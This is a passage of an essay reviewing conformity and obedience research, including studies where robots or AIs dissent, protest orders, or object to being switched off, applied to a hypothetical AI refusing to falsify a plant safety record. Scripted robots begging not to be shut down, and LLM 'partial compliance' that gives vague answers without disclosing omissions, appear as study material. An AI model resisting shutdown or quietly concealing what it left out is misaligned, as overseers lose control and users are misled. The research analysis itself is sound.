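Asch reports that participants felt warm and close to the truthful partner and said he gave them confidence, although they denied that he was why they acted independently. Most of Milgram's participants who refused praised the rebels, and one called them "men of good character". But people can also dislike someone who refuses on principle.

In the first of four studies in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008), people who had agreed to make a speech against their own views disliked someone who had refused on principle. Observers who hadn't taken part preferred the refuser to someone who had complied.

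*Do-gooder derogation* (2011) summarises another of their experiments, which used a racist task. Participants saw a line-up of burglary suspects in which the obvious culprit was the only African American. They then judged a supposed earlier participant, who had either accused the Black suspect or refused to choose and called the task "offensive". Observers preferred the refuser, but participants who had just accused the Black suspect themselves disliked the refuser.

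Participants seem to have disliked the refuser because they expected him to look down on them. Statistically, this expectation accounted for their dislike, which weakened when they had a chance to affirm their own worth. Later experiments suggest that people react to both the moral stance and the rebellion in a principled refusal.

Milgram's participants had also been complying when the rebels quit, but they praised the rebels, perhaps because they could still stop. The man who quit because he didn't want to look callous expected the same contempt as Monin's participants did, and he responded by joining the rebels. Monin's participants had already made their accusation when they learned of the refusal. They couldn't take it back, and thinking less of the refuser may have been the easiest way to keep thinking well of themselves. If that is right, a refusal should attract more followers and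 less resentment when people learn of it in time to act on it.

We shouldn't make too much of the contrast, because the praise came from people who had themselves refused, as nearly everyone in that version did. Monin's participants rated how much they liked the refuser, and people can resent a colleague and still follow him the next time. The evidence from organisations is also mixed. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) note that most organisations have formal ethics policies or codes to encourage moral objections, yet studies conflict on how people receive the objector. Studies of punishment, for example, suggest that an objection can reaffirm shared values and lead to a positive response.

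### What each explanation predicts for a machine

The following are predictions, not findings. They assume that the AI refuses to help with the false pressure-test record and that the employee could still complete it herself.

If an ally works by giving people the idea of refusing, an AI should do nearly as well as a person, provided the employee doesn't mistake its refusal for a technical fault. Giving a reason makes that mistake less likely, so a refusal with a reason should have more effect than one without.

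When Milgram's participants saw two ordinary men refuse, they could infer that refusing was a normal reaction. An employee can infer much less from an AI's refusal about what her colleagues would do. A second person who quit separately would give her new evidence, but a second copy of the same model should add almost none, because she would expect both copies to answer alike.

**Confirmation that the order is wrong** depends on how much she trusts the AI's judgement. She may think it knows the safety rules better than any colleague. But if it has refused a dozen harmless requests that month, she has less reason to trust it, though like the man with the thick glasses, it may still help a little. It should help most when she already has doubts and the AI gives the reason she would have given.

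**The risk of refusing.** A machine ally should be weakest at showing an employee what she risks by refusing. Her manager can't fire an AI, pass it over for promotion or treat it badly at work, so its refusal tells her almost nothing about what would happen to her. She could still learn from the manager's reaction. If he shrugs and drops the matter, she may conclude that he wasn't very committed to the order. If he swears at the screen and turns to her, refusing will look more dangerous than it did before the AI refused.

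**Shared disapproval.** Even if the manager is angry at the AI too, that won't comfort the employee. The AI's refusal may give her an excuse, since "the system won't accept it" is easier to say than "I won't do it", but the excuse fails once the manager points out that she can type the figure in by hand.

A human ally may make a person less willing to obey because she would feel ashamed to be judged by the ally. Machines probably have weaker normative influence, so shame should play a smaller part when the ally is an AI. A log of the conversation could still make her less willing to obey, because she might fear that an inspector would read it later. An ordinary camera might have the same effect, so an experimenter would have to keep the logging constant to measure the effect of the AI's refusal itself.

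**Responsibility.** If an AI has been filling in records for an employee and stops, she alone is responsible for the next false entry, just as Milgram's participants alone were responsible for the shocks once the rebels withdrew. If this explanation is right, a refusal should have a stronger effect when the AI has been sharing the work than when it has only commented on it. The effect would disappear if the employee felt that the AI's objection had fulfilled her own duty to object.

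A human ally's refusal can reduce the authority's power, because a manager who can't control his employees looks weak. If an AI refuses, he may only look as though he has bad software, unless the employee thinks the AI speaks for the company. In one version of Milgram's experiment, two experimenters of equal status gave contradictory orders, and no participant obeyed to the end. An AI that enforces the head office's safety policy might similarly act as a rival authority rather than an ally.

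When everyone else in the office has signed, even a machine's disagreement might help an employee refuse, since even the least accurate dissenters in Asch's experiments freed people to answer correctly. But the AI has to keep disagreeing. If the manager rewords the request and the AI complies, it acts like the partner in Asch's experiments who went over to the majority, and the employee may be no more likely to refuse than if the AI had never objected. Switching the AI off should do less damage, since a partner who simply left lost only some of his influence.

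The employee may doubt the AI's sincerity if she assumes that developers programmed it to object. Its dissent would then resemble a devil's advocate's, and she would have little reason to ask why it objected. This should be less of a problem if the AI gives a reason specific to the case, such as the absence of any pressure reading for that day, than if it uses a stock phrase about ethics, because she can check the specific reason. The AI's lack of a career may also help, because she is less likely to suspect it than a colleague of refusing out of a grudge against the manager.

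If people dislike a principled refuser because they expect him to despise them, they should resent a machine less, as long as they don't think it can despise anyone. An employee who has already signed some false records might accept correction more easily from software than from a colleague who never signed any. But a lecture on integrity from the software could undo that advantage, since she may hear in it the contempt of whoever wrote the software.

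## Can a robot or an AI be the ally?

Researchers have tested a few of these predictions by having a machine play the role of Asch's truthful partner. Their experiments involve group pressure but no orders, so they can test only whether a machine's dissent helps someone resist a majority, which is only part of what the plant employee would need.

### A robot that disagrees with the group

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, put a social robot into groups doing Asch's task. Most earlier studies had set one person against an all-robot group. Qin's team made the robot the minority because they thought people were more likely to meet a lone robot among other people. When the robot gave the correct answer against the majority, participants conformed less and answered more accurately. A human dissenter had a somewhat stronger but comparable effect.

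When the robot dissented with a different wrong answer, participants conformed less but were no more accurate. Asch's task offers three lines, so an answer can match the majority, match the robot or be correct. Since fewer answers matched the majority and no more were correct, more must have matched the robot. Some participants stopped following the majority but took the robot's answer instead of trusting their own eyes.

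Asch's human dissenters sometimes improved people's accuracy even when they were wrong themselves. When one of them gave an even worse answer than the majority's, errors fell to 9%, so most people must have chosen the correct line. Perhaps people feel free to think for themselves when they see another person disagree, while a robot's disagreement only gives them a second answer to choose from. The evidence for this difference is suggestive at best, because Asch's less extreme dissenters also drew people to their own wrong answers, and Qin's team may have missed a small gain in accuracy. Still, if the plant's AI objects to the false entry but wrongly tells the employee that last year's reading will do, she may well enter it.

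### A software agent that disagrees

Most workplace AI has no body, so a result with software is closer to the plant case than a result with a robot. *Advocatus DiaBOTli*, Ballot's master's thesis at Utrecht University, describes an online experiment with 94 people in which a software agent either agreed with a majority of confederates or dissented from it. Participants conformed less when the agent dissented, and the effect was medium-sized. It didn't depend on their attitudes towards AI, though Ballot had expected it to.

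The experiment also compared analytical tasks with social ones. The agent's dissent reduced conformity about equally in both, but it improved accuracy more in the social tasks. Ballot suggests that a machine can weaken a majority's influence on any kind of question, but that its ability to persuade people of its own answer may depend on the kind of question. The larger improvement in social tasks is a little surprising, since earlier research found that people trust artificial agents more in analytical tasks. If the result holds up, it is mildly encouraging for the employee, whose problem is more social than analytical.

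This result should be treated with caution because it comes from one student's experiment, which nobody seems to have repeated. Ballot registered the hypotheses in advance, which makes it less likely that the main result was picked out afterwards. But if half the participants saw each kind of agent, a study of this size would detect a medium-sized effect only about two times in three. It would be much worse at detecting whether the effect differs between tasks or people, so the finding that attitudes made no difference is weak.

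Ballot's comparison is also the one most favourable to the AI. In the plant example, it would be like comparing an AI that objects with an AI that complies, rather than with no AI. The agreeing agent made the majority larger by one, which could explain part of the difference. That part is probably small unless the majority was tiny, because in Asch's experiments a seventh opponent added only about two percentage points to the error rate.

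### When adults ignored robots

The first experiments with groups of robots gave little reason to expect these results, because adults mostly didn't conform to the robots. *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) describes two of those experiments. In 2014 Brandstetter and colleagues seated participants with four small humanoid robots, which all gave the same wrong answer in some rounds of the line task and a verb-tense task. Participants conformed to human actors but not to the robots. Shiomi and Hagita (2016) tried the line task with robots that looked at one another before answering and with robots that didn't coordinate. Neither kind of robot group produced significant conformity.

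*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) found that children conformed to robots' judgments but adults did not. According to Bower in Science News, 60 British adults aged 18 to 69 judged lines, some after hearing three human peers and some while sitting with three robots. The adults usually went along with the human peers' unanimous mistakes but did not conform to the robots. The team then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, and Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* reports that 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'.

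An adult experimenter was in the room with the children, so critics might say the children were responding to her. Vollmer's team replied, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that the robots would still have exerted the pressure. The team added that robots usually belong to someone and may convey indirect pressure from their owners. An employee at the plant may likewise take the AI's objection as the company's.

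Salomons and colleagues thought adults had resisted because the robots were obviously wrong and people had little reason to trust them, so they chose a game with no obvious answer. Participants saw six drawings and picked the one that best fitted a word, such as "irony". In 6 of the 20 rounds, three small snowman-shaped robots all picked the same plausible card, which was different from the participant's. Participants could then change their answers. The 15 people who saw the robots' choices switched to the robots' card in 29% of those rounds. Another 15 people, who didn't see the choices, switched to the same cards in 6%.

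Of the people who saw the robots' choices, 69% said they had switched because they thought the robots were smarter or the group was more likely to be right, and 15% gave other reasons. Nobody mentioned peer pressure, although those who saw the robots' choices reported feeling more pressure when asked to rate it. In the one round where all the participants thought the same card was clearly right, none switched. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 63 people that found both informational and normative conformity, so robots may exert some social pressure.

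People easily lost trust in the robots. When people switched to the robots' answer and found that it was right, they switched again in 55% of the next such rounds. When they found that it was wrong, they switched again in only 29%, and over half of the people misled this way never followed the robots again. With only 15 people, these figures are rough, but they support the prediction that an AI loses influence when it objects to harmless requests.

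A machine's disagreement may also make people hesitate. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people worked beside two robots, matching words to ambiguous pictures. When both robots disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant changed it in about a quarter of trials, and people took longer to confirm their answers. The sample was tiny and came from the building where the researchers worked. But a pause could be valuable when someone is about to follow a harmful order.

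One robot can help people resist a human majority, even though three robots can't sway an adult on the same kind of task. This is probably because an ally has an easier job. Qin's truthful robot only had to confirm what people could see, which is easier than persuading them to deny it, as Vollmer's robots had to do.

Some of the resistance to robots may also be resistance to outsiders in general. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which people conformed 58% of the time to members of their own group, but only 8% of the time to outsiders. If adults see robots as outsiders, we would expect robots to exert little pressure even if nobody doubted their competence.

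### How much of an ally's help is evidence?

Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, tried to measure how much people rely on a colleague as a source of evidence and how much extra weight they give a colleague for being human. They asked 60 people to imagine themselves as assistant physicians choosing between two diagnoses. Each participant saw a symptom that pointed to the right disease two times in three. They also saw one to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians, who were all right equally often.

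The two diseases were equally likely at the start. Each clue in favour of a disease doubles its odds, and each clue against it halves them. A symptom alone makes the disease it points to 67% likely. One colleague who agrees raises this to 80%, and a second raises it to 89%. A single colleague who disagrees lowers it from 67% to 50%. If participants gave a colleague more weight than these odds justified, Zhong's team treated the excess as normative influence. The term here covers more than a wish for approval, since nobody was watching.

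Human and AI clinicians had similar informational influence, but the AI had significantly less normative influence. The team had predicted that people would stand by their own symptom more often when a human colleague confirmed it than when an AI did. A machine ally may therefore provide as much evidence as an equally accurate person, but somewhat less of whatever else makes people trust a colleague. However, the human advantage disappeared in a second experiment, in which the advisers differed in accuracy. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (2026), which reviews earlier work on robots, also reports that people exert more normative influence than machines but about the same informational influence.

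These clinicians appeared only as entries in a medical record. A colleague who stands next to the employee and says "I'm not signing that" could have a much larger advantage over software.

### Allies in a panel of AIs

Some newer experiments put one person in a group with several AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. They then saw the AIs' advice and could change their answer. Each question had only two possible answers, so when two of three AIs disagreed with a participant, the third agreed with the participant, as Asch's truthful partner did.

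| What participants did when most of the AIs disagreed with them | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched, all three AIs against them | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched, one AI on their side | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a correct answer, all three AIs against them | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer, one AI on their side | 60% | 75% | 65% |

One supporting AI roughly halved the rate of switching. Some of that drop was reasonable, because people had better reason to follow a unanimous panel than a split one. Each AI was right 70% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, three AIs that agreed would have been right 93% of the time, compared with 70% for two against one. The real gap was probably smaller, because the AIs had learned from the same data and shared some mistakes. The cases themselves may also have differed, because the researchers didn't arrange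 which ones the AIs disagreed on.

The supporting AI also made people less likely to accept correction when they were wrong and the majority was right. On the income task, they switched 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% when one AI took their side. An ally strengthens the view a person already has, even if it is mistaken, so an employee who wrongly believes that a legitimate instruction is harmful could become more stubborn if an AI agrees with her.

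Participants reported little pressure from the AIs, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. If they felt little pressure, a supporting AI had little to relieve. The results are therefore more useful for judging an ally's value as evidence than for judging the comfort of not standing alone.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tracked opinions as they changed while 127 people in Britain and the United States discussed a factual question and a question of values with three AI agents. In one group, all three agents argued against the participant throughout. In the second, one agent argued against the participant and two supported them. In the third, the participant started with two supporters, but one switched to the opposing side in the third of four rounds and the other in the fourth.

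On factual questions, people changed their minds fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when two supported them. The differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of values. The results may therefore apply less well to harmful orders, since an employee may know what happened and still be unsure whether to refuse.

The agents that changed sides resemble Asch's partner who joined the majority, but their defection did less damage. Opinions on factual questions moved less than they did under constant opposition from all three agents. However, participants became more confident late in the discussion, perhaps because they took the growing agreement as further evidence. Other participants became suspicious when an agent changed its view without explaining why. An AI that objects to the false entry but gives in when the manager rewords his request could therefore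 make the order look more reasonable, or make itself look worthless.

Some people dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and thought the one that disagreed was more independent. This is a particular problem for AI allies. If the AI objects only after the employee says she is worried about the entry, she may think it is just agreeing with her. The same objection would probably carry more weight if the AI raised it first. The AI also shouldn't keep repeating itself, because when agents sounded scripted or unresponsive, participants suspected coordinated pressure and kept their original views. Lee and Lee describe this as *reactance*, the resistance people feel when they think their freedom to choose is being limited.

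### Human and AI pressure on moral judgements

None of those experiments asked people to judge someone's wrongdoing. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, had people read about mildly bad behaviour, such as booing one's own school team, and say whether the person was mainly good or bad. Two weeks later, 103 participants judged the same cases again in a room with three confederates who always gave the opposite answer. The participants changed their judgement 43% of the time. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because the researchers had deliberately chosen ambivalent cases.

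In a second experiment, 138 people heard the opposite answers from avatars in virtual reality. They changed 28% of their judgements, whether they thought people or an AI controlled the avatars. This is the best evidence that a group of machines can sway moral judgements as much as a group of people. But the avatars looked and behaved the same in both cases, so the result may not apply to an AI that appears only as a text box at a chemical plant.

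*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of an AI with that of real people. Its 165 participants faced dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some answered during a video call with six confederates who all gave the same answer. Others heard answers from a single AI, which was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice, either with or without a short justification. A control group answered without any influence. In most rounds, the confederates and the AI chose options that went against accepted moral norms.

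The team reports that the AI with reasons had about as much influence as the six people, while the AI without reasons had clearly less. The scoring is hard to follow, because it measures how far answers were from "predicted" ones that the team derived from the control group, yet treats closeness to them as conformity. The comparison between the answers participants spoke aloud and those they wrote on a private form is simpler and more convincing. The spoken answers differed from the written ones 56% of the time in the human group, 2.6% with the AI with reasons, and 0.8% with the AI without.

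People facing the human majority often said one thing and believed another, as we would expect from normative influence, while people facing the AI almost always said what they had written. One participant, who had heard the AI give no reasons, explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? [...] A crowd might judge me."

This suggests that if the plant employee isn't sure whether the false entry is wrong, an AI ally that gives reasons might change her mind, and she might still hold the new view after the conversation ends. But if she already thinks it is wrong and is only afraid of her manager, the AI has less to offer, because it can't protect her if she refuses and she knows it can't punish her for signing.

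People who feel isolated may also get less help from an AI ally. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, studied 354 people and found that those who reported more social exclusion conformed less to opinions from an AI, but no less to opinions from people. The study relied on self-reported exclusion, so something else about those people could explain the result. Software may therefore be a poor substitute for a human ally for employees without friends at work, who need an ally most.

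### No order, no victim and little to lose

Asch's line task leaves out most of what affects obedience to orders. Haslam and colleagues found eight factors that affect obedience, and only one of them, group pressure to disobey, has a clear equivalent in the line task. The other seven concern the experimenter or the learner, and include how legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, how far he was from the teacher, and how close the teacher was to the learner. An ally who is effective in the line task may be more or less effective when these seven factors are present.

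These experiments didn't involve an order, so they probably make the machines look more effective than they would be at the plant. A participant who disagrees with a majority risks a moment's embarrassment, and someone who rejects an AI panel's advice doesn't even risk that, but the employee could lose her job for disobeying. If she obeys mainly because she fears her manager, another opinion won't remove that fear, however accurate it is.

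However, line tasks may understate an AI ally's influence. Nobody gets hurt when a participant picks the wrong line, so an ally can't appeal to anyone's safety. An AI at the plant can point out that a weak pipe may burn the people working next to it. Milgram's rebels had a similar argument and their influence was very large, so the results from line tasks shouldn't be treated as an upper limit.

Lee and colleagues' experiment with three seniors and a junior is closer to a workplace. In one of its tasks, the group decided whom to promote to team leader, and the AI commented after every eight messages. The researchers had it ask questions in a persuasive tone instead of confronting anyone. The seniors had more power than the junior, but they gave the junior no orders, and the AI didn't object to any wrongdoing. A related paper, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*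 (2025), found that a bot could add missing arguments to a discussion even when people knew it was an AI. Both studies suggest that software can make disagreement more normal in a group, but neither shows that anyone would act on the disagreement if a superior insisted.

We also can't rely on people's opinions of machines that refuse. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants read short scenarios in which someone gave a robot an unsafe command. On a seven-point scale, their trust averaged 2.8 for robots that complied and more than 6 for robots that refused. But these participants were observers. Monin's observers also preferred the person who refused, while the people who had already gone along with the task did not.

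### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have put an objecting AI beside a person under orders from a human authority, though researchers have put machines into most of the other roles in Milgram's laboratory. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a robot gave the orders. Science in Poland reports that 90% of participants followed all the robot's instructions, in a version that stopped at the tenth switch. A machine can evidently serve as an authority, at least in a university laboratory where people have set it up to run the experiment.

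*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* reports that when Bartneck and colleagues put a robot in the learner's place, every participant went to 450 volts. Protests by a robot that people command or mistreat raise different questions from objections by a robot that works beside them.

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, participants were free to choose whether to tell an agent to shock a victim on each of 60 trials. They ordered an average of 24.1 shocks when the agent was a robot and 24.3 when it was a person. In another condition, the experimenter ordered 30 shocks and participants passed the orders on to a human agent. Twelve of the 40 participants said they had deliberately disobeyed on some trials, ten of them to spare the victim. The agents did as they were told, so the study would need a robot agent that sometimes objected to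 an order to test whether an AI's refusal makes people more willing to disobey.

Researchers could directly test whether an AI's refusal makes people more willing to disobey by hiring participants for a day of record-keeping and having a supervisor order them to enter a result for a safety check that nobody did. Some participants would work beside an AI that objects and gives a reason. Others would have an AI that makes the entry, an AI that says nothing, no AI, or a human colleague who objects in the same words. Every participant would need to be able to make the entry by hand, so that the AI's refusal couldn't prevent them from obeying.

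The group with a compliant AI matters because people may be more likely to comply when an AI does. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI agent took part in a persuasive conversation alongside the participant, and people were easier to persuade when the agent gave in.

The supervisor should repeat the order several times after the objection, since some of Milgram's participants took a while to follow the rebels. If 40% of people obeyed beside a human colleague and 50% beside an AI, the experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect the difference.

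The supervisor's reaction is harder to arrange. If he argues with the human colleague but ignores the AI, participants will learn different things about what happens to people who refuse. A script could make him react the same way to both, which would isolate the effect of who objects. But real managers probably treat software differently from their staff, so the researchers would also need a version in which he reacts differently to each.

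## Do people back down when the machine they command objects?

In the experiments with machine allies, a group put pressure on the participant and the machine took the participant's side. When the AI is a tool, the person gives the order and the machine opposes it. If the plant employee asks the software to enter the false result and it refuses, the refusal gets in her way and may give her a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't give her an ally. Researchers have studied this situation mainly with small robots that protest about how people treat them or their work. Studies of language models are larger but mostly measure how people feel about a refusal, not whether they give up what they wanted.

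### The robot and the red tower

In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz tested whether a robot could talk someone out of an order. Each of 20 Tufts University students had to order a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to knock down towers of aluminium cans wrapped in coloured paper. According to the briefing sheet, at least one of the three towers had to fall, but the more cans the robot knocked over, the better the test of its abilities.

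Before the task began, the experimenter left the room, supposedly to check the student's microphone. The robot then put the last can on the red tower, raised its arms in triumph, and told the student it had built the tower itself and was very proud of it. The experimenter came back, carried the robot to the middle of the room, and left again to operate it by remote control.

For ten students, the robot carried out every order. For the other ten, it obeyed orders about the yellow and blue towers but protested about the red one. At the first order, it said it had just built the red tower. At the second, it added that it had worked really hard on it. At the third, it cried "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made sobbing noises. At the fourth, it walked slowly to the tower with its head down and sobbed again around the time the tower fell. If a student sent the robot elsewhere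 after the sobbing and later came back to the red tower, the robot refused at least once more.

The robot refused three times and obeyed the fourth order, so a tower was left standing only if the student stopped giving the order. But the students didn't know that a fourth order would work. Some may have stopped because they thought the robot would never knock the tower down, rather than because they thought it shouldn't.

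All 10 students whose robot obeyed without protest brought the red tower down, compared with 6 of the 10 whose robot protested. Students whose robot protested also felt less comfortable giving the order, averaging 5.0 on a nine-point scale compared with 8.5 for the other group.

Like Ballot's, this experiment compares a machine that objects with one that complies, which makes the objection look more effective than it is. Giving up was also easy. A student who spared the red tower still completed the task as long as another tower fell, and nobody came in to insist on the red one. The plant employee has only one record to falsify, so she has no alternative that would complete her task, and if she gives up, her manager will want to know why.

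### How much can 20 people show?

Briggs and Scheutz report that the difference was statistically significant (p = .043). Four of the 20 students spared the tower. If the protest made no difference, those four would have spared it whatever the robot did. There are 4,845 ways to choose four students out of 20, and in 210 of them all four come from the group whose robot protested, so the probability of that happening by chance is 210/4,845, or 4.3%.

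That calculation is one-sided, so it counts only results in the direction the researchers expected. A protest could also make people more determined, and all four lenient students could just as easily have been in the other group. Counting both possibilities doubles the figure to about .087, which is above the usual significance threshold of .05. The researchers had predicted more hesitation, which partly justifies the one-sided test, but testing whether an objection can also backfire requires the two-sided figure.

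The experiment could hardly have detected a protest making people more likely to knock the tower down. Everyone with the obedient robot knocked it down, so that share could not have been higher with a protesting robot.

Two follow-ups had no comparison group without protests. In the first, 13 more students met the same protesting robot. The paper reports in one place that 8 of them spared the tower, which leaves 5 who destroyed it, but in another that 6 destroyed it. With only 13 students, that one-person difference changes the rate by about eight percentage points.

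In the second follow-up, one robot built the tower while another watched and celebrated. The experimenter then took the builder away, and 14 students gave their orders to the observer, which protested on the builder's behalf. Seven of the 14 spared the tower, so a robot's protest about another robot's work was about as effective as a protest about its own.

### Does the robot need a face or a voice?

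The plant's software has neither, so it matters whether the effect depends on them. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues again had a Nao build the tower while a second robot watched. The second robot then took the orders. For some students it was another Nao, and for others it was a Create, a wheeled robot related to the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Slightly more people overrode the wheeled robot, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

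Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, compared spoken protests with written ones. In the written version, the laptop beeped and displayed the robot's words, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs. More students spared the tower after the written protest, though the difference was again not significant. Despite those counts, the paper concludes from a further analysis that speech probably causes slightly more hesitation. The written version is the closest any of these experiments comes to an AI objecting in a text box, but the words were still presented as those of a robot that was in the room and knelt with its head in its hands.

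| What happened when the student ordered the robot to topple the red tower | Students who brought it down |
|---|---|
| The robot obeyed | 10 of 10 |
| The builder protested, first experiment | 6 of 10 |
| The builder protested, follow-up | 5 or 6 of 13 |
| A second robot protested for the builder | 7 of 14 |
| A second robot protested, humanoid | 9 of 13 |
| A second robot protested, wheeled | 11 of 14 |
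| The builder protested aloud | 13 of 21 |
| The builder protested in writing | 10 of 21 |

In total, 106 students faced a protest from the machine, and about 42% of them left the tower standing. When all of them are compared with the ten who faced no protest, chance alone would produce such a large gap only about 1% of the time. This is stronger evidence of a real effect than the first experiment gave by itself.

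The series is weaker evidence of how large the effect is. It relies on one comparison group of ten people, tested at the beginning. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, which is close to the rate for the humanoid that protested for the builder. The researchers tested the other students later and did not randomly assign them to a protesting or an obedient robot. Running the obedient version again each time would have taken little extra work.

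### Begging to stay on

In other experiments, the robot asks not to be switched off, which is a bigger request than asking to keep its tower. In the first of these, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people spent eight minutes playing the code-breaking game Mastermind with a small robot that had a movable face. They knew from the start that they would have to switch it off afterwards, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter gave the instruction by walkie-talkie, the robot immediately began to beg. Its speech slowed down as the participant turned the dial and sped up again if they turned it back.

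All 38 participants switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds if it had been clever and agreeable during the game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. The experimenter gave the instruction only once, and participants were free to leave the robot on, although people sometimes cite the experiment as if he had insisted. Since the robot begged every time, we can't tell from this experiment whether begging made any difference.

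*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, by Horstmann and colleagues, compares a robot that objected to being switched off with one that didn't. In the experiment, 85 people spent ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with a Nao robot, then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot pleaded with 43 of them not to, saying it was scared of the dark, and 13 of them left it on. Of the 42 who heard no plea, only one left it on.

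This difference of 28 percentage points is the strongest evidence that a robot's objection changes what people do, since the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random and the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the order was extremely weak, and participants were divided over whether the announcement was a request or a free choice. On average, they rated it almost exactly halfway between the two.

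The difference between 13 of 43 and none of 38 is too large to be luck. The experiments used different robots and games, so we can't be sure what caused it, but the instruction is the obvious candidate. The stakes were higher for Bartneck's robot than for Horstmann's, yet nobody spared it. If one sentence over a walkie-talkie can cancel the effect of a robot's begging, a manager standing at an employee's desk probably can too.

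In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007), an experimenter did insist, but the robot never objected. Twenty-five students played for three minutes with a toy-sized crawling robot that followed a torch beam. The experimenter then handed them a hammer and told them to kill it, supposedly to stop it from passing its faulty genes to the next generation of robots. If they hesitated, he repeated that this was absolutely necessary, and he would have stopped if anyone had refused three times in a row. All of them hit the robot, though several said they felt bad about it and one called it inhumane. A camera fault lost the sound, so nobody could count how often the experimenter had to repeat himself.

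In the robot version of Milgram's experiment, too, participants showed compassion for the robot but obeyed the experimenter's orders to harm it until the experiment ended.

### Pity, respect or agreement?

When the studies asked people for their reasons, pity was common. Of the 14 people who left Horstmann's robot on, including the one who hadn't heard it plead, 8 felt sorry for it, 6 didn't want to act against its will, and a few had other reasons, such as being afraid of doing something wrong. If people leave the tower standing because they feel sorry for a sobbing robot, the results have little to do with the chemical plant, where the software doesn't sob and its objection concerns other people's safety.

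People gave different reasons for sparing the tower when the robot protested in writing. In the spoken version of the experiment, 4 of the 6 students who gave a reason mentioned the robot's emotional display. In the written version, 10 of 11 mentioned its reluctance, and only one mentioned its crying posture. The written protest was at least as effective, so a robot evidently doesn't need audible sobs to change people's minds. But people can excuse a reluctant robot from a task without thinking the task is wrong, as they might excuse a colleague.

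Other results suggest that pity isn't the whole explanation. Among the students whose robot protested in Briggs and Scheutz's experiments, those who destroyed the tower felt about as uncomfortable giving the order as those who spared it. In Horstmann's experiment, people liked the robot more when it had joked and talked about itself, but they were no more likely to leave it on. If pity were decisive, we would expect the most uncomfortable or most attached people to give in.

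In the experiment with the wheeled robot, the students who destroyed the red tower and those who spared it differed most in what they thought the robot's job was. When asked to rate from 1 to 9 how far the robot was "supposed to" knock the tower down, those who had destroyed it gave an average of 7.7, and those who had spared it gave 3.9. Perhaps the robot's protest led some students to conclude that the red tower wasn't part of the task. This would be closer to what the plant needs, because an employee who concludes that falsifying records isn't part of her job has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on feeling sorry for anyone. However, the students gave their ratings after they had acted, so they may have been justifying what they had done.

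In the follow-up with 13 students, those who destroyed the tower were more inclined to think that someone was controlling the robot remotely, which was true. An employee might similarly dismiss a refusal they think is just the software company's caution. But the same doubt applies here, because the students may have adopted this belief afterward to excuse making the robot cry. The effect also didn't appear when the second robot protested.

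None of these experiments gave people much moral reason to agree with the robot. Nobody gets hurt when a tower of cans falls over, and the robot could have built another. To separate pity from agreement, researchers would have to vary the emotion and the reason independently. One robot could calmly explain that the falling cans might hit someone, another could sob without explaining anything, and a third could do both. If the calm explanation worked best, software would have good prospects of persuading people by explaining its objections. If only the sobbing worked, designers would face an awkward choice, because people would give in to a distressed machine whether or not it was right. Briggs and Scheutz warn that emotional displays could steer people towards harm as well as away from it.

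### Refusals from language models

Language models refuse without any show of distress, and users generally dislike the refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had 480 people in the United States play users with either a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, a participant who asked for classic jokes might be a humorist putting together a coffee-table book or someone who wanted material to offend a particular group. The researchers had written the replies in advance with the help of a language model. Each reply answered fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, declined but suggested a safer topic, or gave a vague general answer without mentioning that it left anything out. The paper calls this last kind partial compliance.

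Participants rated full answers highest, even when they were playing someone malicious. Flat refusals lowered ratings the most. Partial compliance lowered them less than half as much, and other kinds of refusal fell in between. Participants playing malicious users also reacted more negatively to refusals than those playing harmless users, even though refusing a harmless request is harder to justify. But these participants were acting, and some may have been annoyed only because they thought their character would be, so the result may not hold for real people with harmful plans.

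People like partial compliance because it hides the refusal, but it also hides the objection, which is a problem if refusals are meant to change people's minds. Suppose the plant's software answered the employee's request with a few paragraphs on how companies document pressure tests. She might be less irritated than if it had refused outright, but she would learn nothing about whether the entry was wrong. She would probably think the software had misunderstood her and type in the figure herself.

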